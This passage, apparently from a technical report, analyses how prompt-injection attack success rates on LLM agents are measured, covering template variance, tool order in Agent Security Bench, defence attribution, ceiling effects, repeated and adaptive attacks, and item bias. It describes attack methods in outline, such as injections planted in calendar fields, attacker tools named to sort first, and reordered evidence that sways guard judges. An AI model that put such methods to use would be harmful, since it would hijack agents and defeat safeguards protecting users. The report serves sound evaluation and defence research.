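Maple and colleagues conclude that the three templates complement each other because they succeed on different requests, but using three templates also means three tries at each request. If the templates' successes were independent, at least one template would have succeeded on 93% of requests for Mistral-7B and 96% for Qwen3-0.6B. The actual figures are slightly lower, so the successes overlapped more than chance would predict. A fairer test would compare the three templates with three runs of the best one.

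Wording also affects results on tests without an attacker. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from eight standard benchmarks without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos or rephrasing them. A single such change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. These changes accounted for up to half the variance in a model's results, though the researchers ran each version only once, so some of that is chance.

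Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found much smaller effects of prompt wording. On a chat-safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. This seems to refer to the wording of the judge's instructions, so the result has little bearing on attack templates. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Romanou and colleagues also used, Messing's four prompt versions moved average accuracy only between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing kept the question and answer format constant, while Romanou and colleagues included typos and stray characters. The variance of a facet depends on which versions the analyst includes, so a tester needs to run a pilot with the templates that matter for their benchmark.

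When a language model writes the attacks, that model is also a facet. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had one model, the auditor, probe chat models over several turns while another, the judge, graded the conversations. After allowing for the other two factors, the model under test explained 52% of the variance in scores, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. These shares have different denominators, so they don't add up to 100%. Gautam and colleagues conclude that changing the auditor alters the comparison between two models, while much of the judge's effect cancels out, though they didn't measure how much. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, a better-trained attacker also altered the comparison between models.

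### Tool order in Agent Security Bench

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that ASB's results depend on Python's hash seed, a random number that Python generates each time a program runs. Each ASB case gives the agent two ordinary tools and one attacker tool. The benchmark's code collects their names in a Python set, which has no fixed order, and then converts the set to a list. The order of that list depends on hashes, which are numbers that Python computes from the names and the seed, so the seed determines where the attacker's tool appears in the list the agent sees. In one case, where Llama-3.1-8B played a psychological counsellor, the attack failed when the attacker's tool came last and succeeded when it came first.

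Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight agents on 400 cases, on servers configured to give the same output every time. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced every verdict. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, and between 2.3% and 9.5% on average for the other six agents. However, the ASR moved by at most 5 points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The tool order appears to be the only cause, since the verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order.

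Sorting the tool list alphabetically keeps the order constant but also changes the ASR. The names of ASB's attacker tools start with capital letters, and those of its ordinary tools start with lowercase letters. Computers usually sort capitals first, so a sorted list always starts with the attacker's tool. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 48.2% with a sorted list and 29.5% with a reverse-sorted one. Two other agents' ASRs were 6.5 and 6.6 points higher with the sorted list, and the remaining four agents' ASRs differed by at most 2.5 points. This agent-by-order interaction affects comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart with the reverse-sorted list and 12.6 points apart with the sorted one.

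Bounite and Iklassov solve this with a keyed order. The tester draws a random key. For each case, a program computes a number for each tool from the key, the case's identifier and the tool's content, then lists the tools from lowest number to highest. This shuffles the tools differently for each case, and anyone who has the key can reproduce the order. The order doesn't depend on the hash seed, and naming patterns in the benchmark don't consistently put one kind of tool first. With keyed orders, changing the seed altered none of the seven agents' verdicts.

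Changing the key still changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, about as many as changing the seed. For this agent, the choice of key alone gives a single run's ASR a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which a tester can reduce to about 0.5 by averaging over eight keys. The average over 12 keys was 38.1%, which estimates the ASR when the attacker's tool is equally likely to appear anywhere in the list.

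These findings about the seed apply only to open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. On commercial services, repeating a run changed 13.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts and 8.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's, so Bounite and Iklassov couldn't tell how much the seed contributed.

### Separating a defence's effect from the tool order's

A difference of a few points in ASR can decide whether a defence seems to work. ASB's paper reports 39 effects of its three prompt-based defences, each as a single figure with no measure of variance. Bounite and Iklassov count 32 of these effects as 5 points or smaller, and in their runs, changing only the hash seed moved an agent's ASR by as much as 5 points.

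Their framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), includes a test for this:

1. Run the agent under two hash seeds, both with and without the defence.
2. For each version of the agent, count the share of verdicts that differ between the two seeds.
3. Add the two shares to get a margin.
4. Attribute the change in ASR to the defence only if it exceeds the margin under both seeds.

Each changed verdict moves the ASR by one case, so the margin is the largest effect that this many changed verdicts could have if they all shifted the comparison in the same direction.

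ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with another. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, which gives a margin of 25.8 points. Both reductions are far below that margin, so the effect fails the test. The instructional prevention defence wraps a warning around the task. It lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's ASR by 26.2 and 25.1 points, and this effect passes because both reductions exceed the margin of 6.2 points.

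Bounite and Iklassov tested 18 combinations of agent and defence, and five effects passed. Three were reductions in ASR from instructional prevention. The other two came from delimiters, which mark where the user's task begins and ends. Delimiters lowered the ASR of Qwen3.5-9B by about 8 points but raised that of Qwen3-8B by 18 to 20.5 points.

The test is strict on purpose. The sandwich lowered Qwen3-32B's ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points but failed the test because both reductions were smaller than the 21.0-point margin. Such a strict test makes sense when somebody may have chosen the seed, such as a developer who tried several and reported the one that made their defence look best. A tester who draws the keys at random can use a more sensitive test, which runs the agent with and without the defence under the same keys. With eight new keys, the sandwich lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR every time,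 by 4.8 points on average. If the defence did nothing and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. After correction for testing two agents, the p-value is 0.016. The sandwich therefore seems to help this agent a little, although the effect couldn't be attributed to it under the strict test.

### Inactive agents and failed runs

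Some of the defences lowered the ASR mainly by stopping the agent from calling tools. An ASB attack can succeed only if the agent calls a tool, so the ASR is the share of runs with a tool call multiplied by the success rate in those runs. The table shows how both factors changed under one seed.

| Agent and defence | Runs with a tool call | ASR in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% |
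| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% |

With delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B acted about half as often but became no harder to hijack, and ASB counted the inactive runs as failed attacks. Instructional prevention made Mistral-Nemo-12B more resistant when it acted, but 76 of the 110 attacks the defence stopped ended without a tool call. The defence also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 50.5% to 17.0%.

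Crashed runs cause a similar error. ASB's software sends two system messages in a row, which the standard input formats of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B don't allow. In four runs of the unmodified software, the server rejected all 400 requests, so no attack reached a model. ASB still reported an ASR of 0% for each run.

Partial failures are harder to notice. Mistral-Nemo-12B had an ASR of 30.5% with no defence and 30.0% with delimiters, so the delimiters seemed to make no difference. But the server had rejected 71 of the 400 requests in the run with delimiters and only 4 in the run without. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the delimiters raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov therefore label failed runs "inconclusive", instead of counting them as successful or failed attacks, and report their share next to the ASR. If the agent received the task but chose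 not to act, they count the attack as failed, but they also report how often the agent acted.

### Averages and worst cases

Like the testlet model, the reliability formula treats templates as if they were chosen at random, but an attacker will look for the one that works. Maple and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B can be read as success rates for three kinds of attacker. An attacker who picks a template at random succeeds 59% of the time, one who knows the best template succeeds 69% of the time, and one who can try all three on every request succeeds 88% of the time.

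Averaging over templates can also rank two agents in the wrong order when attackers can look for the template that works best. Suppose one agent has an ASR of 15% with each of eight templates, while another has 5% with seven of them and 70% with the eighth. The second agent has the lower average, 13% against 15%, but an attacker who finds the eighth template will succeed 70% of the time.

Which figure to report depends on who controls the facet.

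| Facet | Who controls it | Suitable figure |
|---|---|---|
| User task | The user | Average |
| Attack template | The attacker | Worst case, with the average for comparison |
| Placement | Partly the attacker | Worst case among places the attacker can write to |
| Tool order | Usually the scaffold | Average over keyed orders, or the order the product uses |
| Scaffold | The developer | The one in use, or an average over several for claims about the model |

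An attacker controls only part of some facets. Someone who sends a meeting invitation can choose whether to put the attack in its title or its description, but usually can't control which other events the calendar tool returns with it. A tester should use the worst case across title and description, and average over the other events. An attacker can also influence tool order by publishing a tool and choosing its name, if the scaffold sorts tools by name. In that case, the relevant ASR for Llama-3.1-8B on ASB is 48.2%, not the average of 38.1%.

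Worst cases are harder to estimate than averages. If eight templates each have a true ASR of 10% and a tester tries each on 50 tasks, the highest observed ASR will average about 16%, purely by chance. To avoid this bias, the tester can pick the worst template using half the tasks and estimate its ASR on the other half. Even then, the result is only the worst case among the templates tested, and a skilled attacker may find a stronger one.

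The same reasoning applies to language models that guard agents by approving or blocking their tool calls. Bounite and Iklassov showed seven such judges 98 proposed calls and rearranged the evidence for each without changing its content. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave different decisions on 7% of the proposals, and the other six did so on 17% to 91%. Whoever assembles the request can choose the order, so an average over random orders would understate the risk. Bounite and Iklassov propose showing the judge three keyed orders and accepting a decision only if all three answers agree. This reduced the rate of contradictory decisions on the same proposal from 3% to 47%, depending on the judge, to at most 2%. But the judges then reached no decision on 5% to 65% of proposals, which a human would have to review or the system would have to refuse.

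## Ceiling effects and what a near-zero attack success rate shows

When most agents withstand nearly every attack, their attack success rates (ASRs) bunch near zero and the test can no longer rank them. This ceiling effect has already occurred in some agent benchmarks. TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped its Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The replacement, which Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5's ASR on the new benchmark was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15.

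According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. If each attack counts as one independent case, Opus 5 and Fable 5 differ by about nine attacks out of 1,130, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Telling agents apart takes far more attacks when their attack success rates (ASRs) are low. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between ASRs of 5% and 50% needs about 15 attacks per agent. For ASRs of 0.1% and 1%, which also differ tenfold, the tester needs about 1,060 per agent.

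Changes near the ceiling also look small when a developer reports the share of attacks a model withstood. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's robustness score on known attacks, which is one minus the ASR, was 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The ASR therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or roughly eighteenfold.

### What zero successes rule out

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest success rate compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be 1%.

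Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 2.3% if the scenarios are independent and fairly represent the ones that matter. Running each scenario ten times would not give 1,290 independent trials.

Shared templates weaken the bound in the same way. Suppose a tester's 300 attempts combine ten templates with 30 tasks each. If the template alone decides whether an attack works, the tester has effectively run ten trials, and up to 26% of such templates could work. Even if results that share a template have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

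The bound also covers only attacks like those tested. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. If the attempts were independent, that would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. Other tests of Opus 4.6 support this caution. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

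### Resistance estimates at the ceiling

Item response models seem to avoid the ceiling effect, because they can give different θ estimates to agents with almost identical scores. Spagliardi and colleagues report this for Anthropic Red Team, a chat-safety benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people. Of 77 models, 67 had safety scores above 0.95, yet their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

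The difference between the two ends of that range is probably real, but a count of unsafe responses already shows it. A model that scored 0.957 gave 43 unsafe responses, while one that scored 0.999 gave one. Converting those scores to log-odds, without a response model, puts them 3.8 units apart. Much of the apparent extra resolution therefore comes from the logistic scale, which stretches small differences near 100%.

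Separating models near the top is harder. In this invented example, 1,000 attacks all have a = 1 and b = −1. The number that succeed against each of four agents ranges from 0 to 43. The table shows each agent's most probable θ under the usual standard normal prior and under one with twice the standard deviation.

| Attacks failed | θ, prior SD of 1 | Standard error | θ, prior SD of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
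| 43 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 0.27 | 3.51 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.40 | 5.09 |
| 0 | 4.42 | 0.43 | 5.57 |

The attacks are far too weak for the last two agents, so each result carries little information about them. Their θ estimates differ by 0.17, which is less than half a standard error. Widening the prior raises the last agent's estimate by more than a unit but barely moves the first agent's. Because the last agent never failed, the data show only that its θ is high, and the prior determines how high the estimate is.

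Spagliardi and colleagues report no standard errors for the top models. They describe the gap between scores of 0.957 and 0.999 as "nearly five standard units", but these can't be standard deviations among the models, because 87% of the models have a θ of 1.19 or more, and a standard normal distribution would put only 12% of them there. The θ values are probably this high because the fitting program assumed that item difficulties cluster around zero. When most items are very easy, that assumption raises the models' θ instead of letting the difficulties fall.

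The study's high correlation between θ and the safety score doesn't establish the order of the top models, because both come from the same responses. A better check would be to split the 1,000 items into two halves, estimate θ from each, and correlate the estimates among the 67 high scorers alone. The judge would also have to make few errors, because one wrong verdict can raise a model's failures from one to two.

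Ceiling effects depend on the benchmark as well as the models. On three of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, no model scored above 0.95.

### Adaptive testing

If most attacks in a bank say little about a given agent, a tester can save money by running only the informative ones. Computerised adaptive testing, which educational testers developed for examinations, chooses them during the test:

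1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused attack at the current θ, and pick the attack with the most.
3. Run that attack and record the result.
4. Estimate θ again from all the results so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

The three invented attacks used earlier to explain Fisher information can serve as a small bank. At θ = 0, the matched attack (a = 2, b = 1) has the most information, so it comes first. If the agent withstands it, the estimate of θ rises to 1.0 and the strong attack (a = 1, b = 2.5) comes next. If the agent fails it, the estimate falls to −0.17 and the weak attack (a = 1, b = −1) comes next.

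Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated each benchmark on some of the models and tested the method on ten others, repeating this over 70 to 100 random splits. They measured success by the rank correlation between the short test's estimates and the full benchmark's scores. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items gave a correlation of at least 0.90, and the correlation that the better of two random-selection methods gave with the same number of items.

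| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items | Longest test on which adaptive selection led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 |

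Adaptive selection cuts the number of items needed on AIR-Bench by 99.9%, but random selection did almost as well with 38 items, which is still under 1% of the benchmark. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection at every useful test length. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the pattern on AIR-Bench to a shortage of highly discriminating items, which leaves the algorithm little to choose from once it has used them.

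Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar limit when they predicted full scores. About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the study's eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across all eight, which 25 adaptively chosen items predicted about as well as roughly 55 random ones.

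A tester can also give every model the same short list of items, chosen in advance. In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, the best lists of this kind needed only slightly more items than adaptive tests on most benchmarks. Fixed lists are also easier to reuse. Either method is worthwhile only if the tester will use the calibrated item bank many times.

All of these results come from chat models answering single prompts. The savings could matter more for agents, since one attack may require a fresh container and dozens of model calls. But adaptive selection relies on good estimates of a and b, and agent benchmarks rarely test enough agents to produce them.

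A short test also can't have a higher ceiling than the bank it draws from, whatever rule is used to select the attacks. Suppose the hardest attacks in a bank have b = 2 and a = 1, and an agent has θ = 6. Each of these attacks provides information of only 0.018, so the tester would need about 630 of them to reduce the standard error to 0.3, compared with 45 attacks at b = 6.

The rule even selects poor attacks when an agent's resistance is far above the difficulty of every attack in the bank. If the agent is four units above the difficulty of two attacks, one with a discrimination of a = 0.5 provides more information (0.026) than one with a = 2 (0.001), because the agent's chance of withstanding the second is almost 100%. The rule therefore favors attacks with low discrimination, whose results may have little to do with resistance.

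Testers can avoid a ceiling effect by weakening the system instead of strengthening the attacks. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without them, while an early version of Mythos had 5.9% without them. The rates without safeguards separate the models clearly. But they describe a different system from the one customers use, and a safeguard may help one model more than another.

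### Success over many attempts

A near-zero ASR for one attempt can grow quickly when the attacker tries again. If attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected ASR after K independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over all attacks.

For a given one-attempt ASR, repetition helps the attacker most when every case is equally vulnerable. The last column below gives the ASR that repeated attempts would produce in that case, calculated from the rounded one-attempt figures. The measured figures come from Anthropic's tests, as reported by TechFeed for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5.

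| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (K) | Measured ASR after K | ASR if all cases were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, replacement benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
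| Opus 5, replacement benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The rows show that some cases are much harder to attack than others. In the graphical interface test, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the cases, although one attempt in six succeeded on average. With safeguards on, all 200 failed in 43% of the cases. For Opus 5, the ASR rose tenfold over 15 attempts, so the few successes were not confined to a few cases where the attack always works. Fifteen attempts are too few to show where the rate would level off. Because the tests differ, the rows don't show how much the models improved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

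Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the rise slows down. In earlier data, attackers had tried to jailbreak chat models many times with each of 159 harmful prompts. For most models, the negative logarithm of the average ASR fell as a power law, a·K^(−b), where K is the number of attempts per prompt. When the ASR is close to 100%, this quantity is almost equal to the share of prompts that have not yet worked. The power law was puzzling because, for any single prompt with success probability p per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^K, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law.

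The power law arises because prompts differ in their probability of success. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^K over them gives 1/(K + 1), so 9% of prompts have still not succeeded after 10 attempts, and 1% after 100. If every prompt had a probability of 0.5 instead, only 0.1% would remain after 10. After many attempts, the easy prompts have all succeeded, and the prompts with tiny probabilities determine how fast the remaining share shrinks.

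Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means more prompts near zero and slower progress for the attacker. With b = 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts halve the share of unbroken prompts. For one model, Llama 3 8B, this share fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the attacker.

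This suggests that testers can better forecast the ASR over many attempts by fitting a distribution to the number of successes on each attack and calculating the average from it, instead of extending a line through the measured ASRs. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this method made the relative error in the power-law exponent about ten times smaller. The forecast still depends on probabilities too small for the test to observe. For example, ten failed runs of one attack are consistent with a success probability anywhere from zero to 26%. Biroli (2026) also challenges the power law itself in *Escaping Alignment*, finding that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, which makes long extrapolations riskier.

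### Attackers who adapt

The formula for K attempts assumes that the attacker has the same skill on every attempt, but a real attacker can learn from each failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes for browser agents in *BrowseSafe++*. Their benchmark has 38,675 attacked web pages, most built around injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. For 1,024 tasks, they first tried the original injection on each of seven agents. If the injection failed, an automated attacker revised it in response to the agent's behaviour and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. A program checked the agent's answer and any changes the agent had made against a fixed success criterion.

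| Agent | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

Kimi K2 went from a tie for second place to last, and Sonnet 5 went from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.33. Chance in the first column can't easily explain the reversal, because the original injections succeeded 6 times against Kimi K2 and 21 times against Sonnet 5, a difference that would rarely arise if the two were equally resistant. A tester could therefore have found a statistically significant difference on the fixed attacks and still picked the wrong agent for a site that attracts persistent attackers.

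Some of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the original injections 64 times, but the formula for K attempts limits how high an ASR repetition alone could produce. Starting from 0.59%, independent repetition would produce an ASR of at most 31%, or 56% if the true starting rate was at the top of its 95% interval. Kimi K2 reached 95% and Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, so revising the attacks clearly helped. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could have produced an ASR of up to 73%, and the data can't separate the two causes.

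In item response terms, the attacker was creating new, harder items for each agent. The search raised the log-odds of success by about 8 units against Kimi K2 and 3 against Sonnet 5. An equal rise against every agent would have kept the agents in the same order. Part of the difference may come from how well the attacker suited each target. Three models wrote the revised attacks, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, were also targets.

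The adapted test has a floor effect for weaker agents, since four of the seven agents have ASRs between 93% and 95%, too close together to rank usefully. Attack goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, separated the agents better than goals that only altered its answer. Sonnet 5's ASR was 7.90% for goals that required a change and 40.57% for goals that only altered the answer, while GPT-5.5's ASRs were 28.52% and 81.43%.

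A defence also looks less effective when the attacker can adapt. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect injections and block the pages that contained them, then used it to protect Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It cut the attack success rate by 66% on the first attempt (from 4.00% to 1.37%), by 24% after eight attempts (from 78.91% to 60.35%) and by 10% after 64 (from 93.55% to 84.18%). It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

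### Average risk and the strongest attack

An attacker will look for the one template that works, which is an objection to averaging over templates. The same objection applies to averaging over a whole bank of attacks and to θ. An agent can withstand 999 attacks in 1,000 and still have a weakness that anyone who finds it can use every time.

Stronger attackers find weaknesses that weaker ones miss. OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with human red-teamers on indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. A report based on the human attempts alone would have made most of the vulnerable scenarios look safe.

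Nobody can measure the strongest possible attack directly. A failed search shows only that this attacker didn't find a weakness with this budget, so worst-case figures depend on the attacker's skill, just as averages depend on the choice of attacks. A successful search does prove that a weakness exists. GPT-Red's 84% is therefore a lower limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios, since it may have missed weaknesses in the rest.

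Averages also describe a real risk. Many injections on the web are fixed texts that attackers never tested on the agent reading them. For those, the 0.49–4.00% success rates that Chen and colleagues measured with unrevised injections are closer to what users face than the rates after 64 attempts. The average also helps a company estimate how many incidents to expect across millions of page visits. Determined attackers have more reason to persist against an agent that guards money or credentials, so its owner should give more weight to the results of an adaptive search.

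Item response models could still be useful for adaptive attacks if each item specified the attacker and its budget as well as the task and the goal. The item "this attacker gets 64 attempts at this task" has one outcome per agent, so it can have a difficulty. Chen and colleagues' results give some evidence that such items would fit a common scale. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on 314 tasks, and on 284 of them (90%) it also succeeded against all six other agents. A single scale of difficulty would produce this kind of overlap, whereas the share would be about 40% if successes against different agents were unrelated. The difference between answer-only goals and goals that require changes probably explains part of the pattern, and seven agents are far too few to calibrate 1,024 items. A calibration would also hold only as long as testers could keep using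 the same attacker.

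## Differential item functioning between model families and versions

In Chen and colleagues' browser test, searching for stronger attacks helped the attacker far more against Kimi K2 than against Sonnet 5. The two models may differ in resistance, or the attacks may have suited one of them better. A common scale works only if each attack is about equally strong against all agents of equal resistance, whoever built them. School examiners similarly check whether a question is harder for girls than for boys of equal ability. The published checks on AI models use chat-safety or capability benchmarks, not attacks on agents.

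### Unequal items and unequal agents

A test is measurement invariant if group membership tells us nothing more about the results once we know the trait. *Position* gives the formal definition, which Meredith published in 1993. For a single attack it becomes:

P(resist | θ, family) = P(resist | θ)

An attack shows differential item functioning (DIF) if this equation does not hold, so that agents with the same θ but from different families have different chances of withstanding it. *Position* argues that researchers can't assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

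Model families can differ in success rates without DIF. In an invented example, agents with low θ withstand an attack half the time and agents with high θ withstand it 90% of the time, whichever family they belong to. If 80% of one family's agents have high θ and only 20% of the other's do, the families withstand the attack 82% and 58% of the time. This gap reflects a real difference in resistance, because agents with the same θ are equally likely to withstand the attack in both families. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found something similar on HarmBench, the chat-safety benchmark. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51, yet no item showed significant DIF between the two groups.

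Invariance can also fail for a whole test. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave human personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also didn't follow the five-factor pattern found in people, so a score on such a test doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

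DIF is uniform if an attack is stronger against one family by the same amount at every level of resistance. In the 2PL, the attack then has a different difficulty b for each family but the same discrimination a. DIF is non-uniform if a differs between families. Suppose an attack has b = 0 for both families, but a = 2 for the first and a = 0.5 for the second. At the same θ, the first family's agents are more likely to withstand the attack than the second's if θ is above zero, and less likely if θ is below zero.

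### Three tests on one attack

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts agents into groups with similar θ and compares the two families within each group. The family under study is called the focal group and the other is called the reference group. In this invented example, 200 agents each face one attack once.

| Estimated θ | Family | Withstood | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Focal | 15 | 35 |
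| High | Reference | 45 | 5 |
| High | Focal | 36 | 14 |

In each θ group, the analyst multiplies the reference agents that withstood the attack by the focal agents that failed, and divides by the group's size. The sum of these numbers is the numerator of the common odds ratio. The denominator does the same with the reference agents that failed and the focal agents that withstood the attack:

odds ratio = (30·35/100 + 45·14/100) / (20·15/100 + 5·36/100) = 16.8 / 4.8 = 3.5

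At equal θ, the reference agents' odds of withstanding the attack are therefore 3.5 times the focal agents'. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts this odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.9. A negative value means the item favours the reference group.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual ETS categories. DIF is negligible if its size is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, large if its size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise. The standard error here is about 0.8, so the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to −1.4 and the DIF counts as large.

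Logistic regression uses each agent's estimated θ directly instead of sorting agents into groups:

log-odds of resisting = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

The variable g is 0 for reference agents and 1 for focal agents. A non-zero β₂ with β₃ = 0 means uniform DIF, and a non-zero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. In the worked example, β₂ would be about −1.25 (−ln 3.5), and β₃ would be about zero because the odds ratio is 3.5 in both θ groups. Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF. For the attack with a = 2 in one group and a = 0.5 in the other, the odds ratio would be above 1 among resistant agents and below 1 among susceptible ones, and the two could cancel out when pooled.

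The item-response likelihood ratio test fits the 2PL twice, once with the attack's a and b equal in both families and once with them free to differ. Both fits let the families differ in average θ and hold the parameters of a set of other attacks, the anchors, equal across families. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which measures how much letting a and b differ improves the fit. If the log-likelihood rises from −1,204.0 to −1,198.5, the statistic is 11.0. With two extra parameters, a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The test doesn't treat the estimates of θ as exact, but it needs many agents to estimate separate item parameters for each family.

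### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues ran the published DIF study closest to one on attacks. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items, using Mantel–Haenszel with three ability bands. To set a cutoff for unusual results, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. Thirteen items exceeded the cutoff, and 17 did in a logistic regression.

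Estimating ability separately for three kinds of item (direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) reduced the number of flagged items to one under Mantel–Haenszel and two under logistic regression. Reproducing a copyrighted text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it, so two models can be equally good at refusing dangerous requests and still differ on these items. A single ability score mixes the two traits, and the difference appears as DIF. The same would happen in an agent benchmark that estimated one θ from both urgent notices and plain requests.

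However, Stewart and colleagues caution that matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers. For example, if Anthropic's models were stricter about all copyright requests, their overall copyright score would rise too, so no single item would stand out.

The small groups are another limitation. If models withstand an item about 70% of the time, a single comparison of 21 models with 11 reaches significance only when the odds ratio is about 5 or more. Correcting for 398 comparisons raises that threshold to roughly 20. The 13 flagged items must therefore show large differences between the developers, and both analyses could have missed many smaller ones.

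### Few agents and repeated runs

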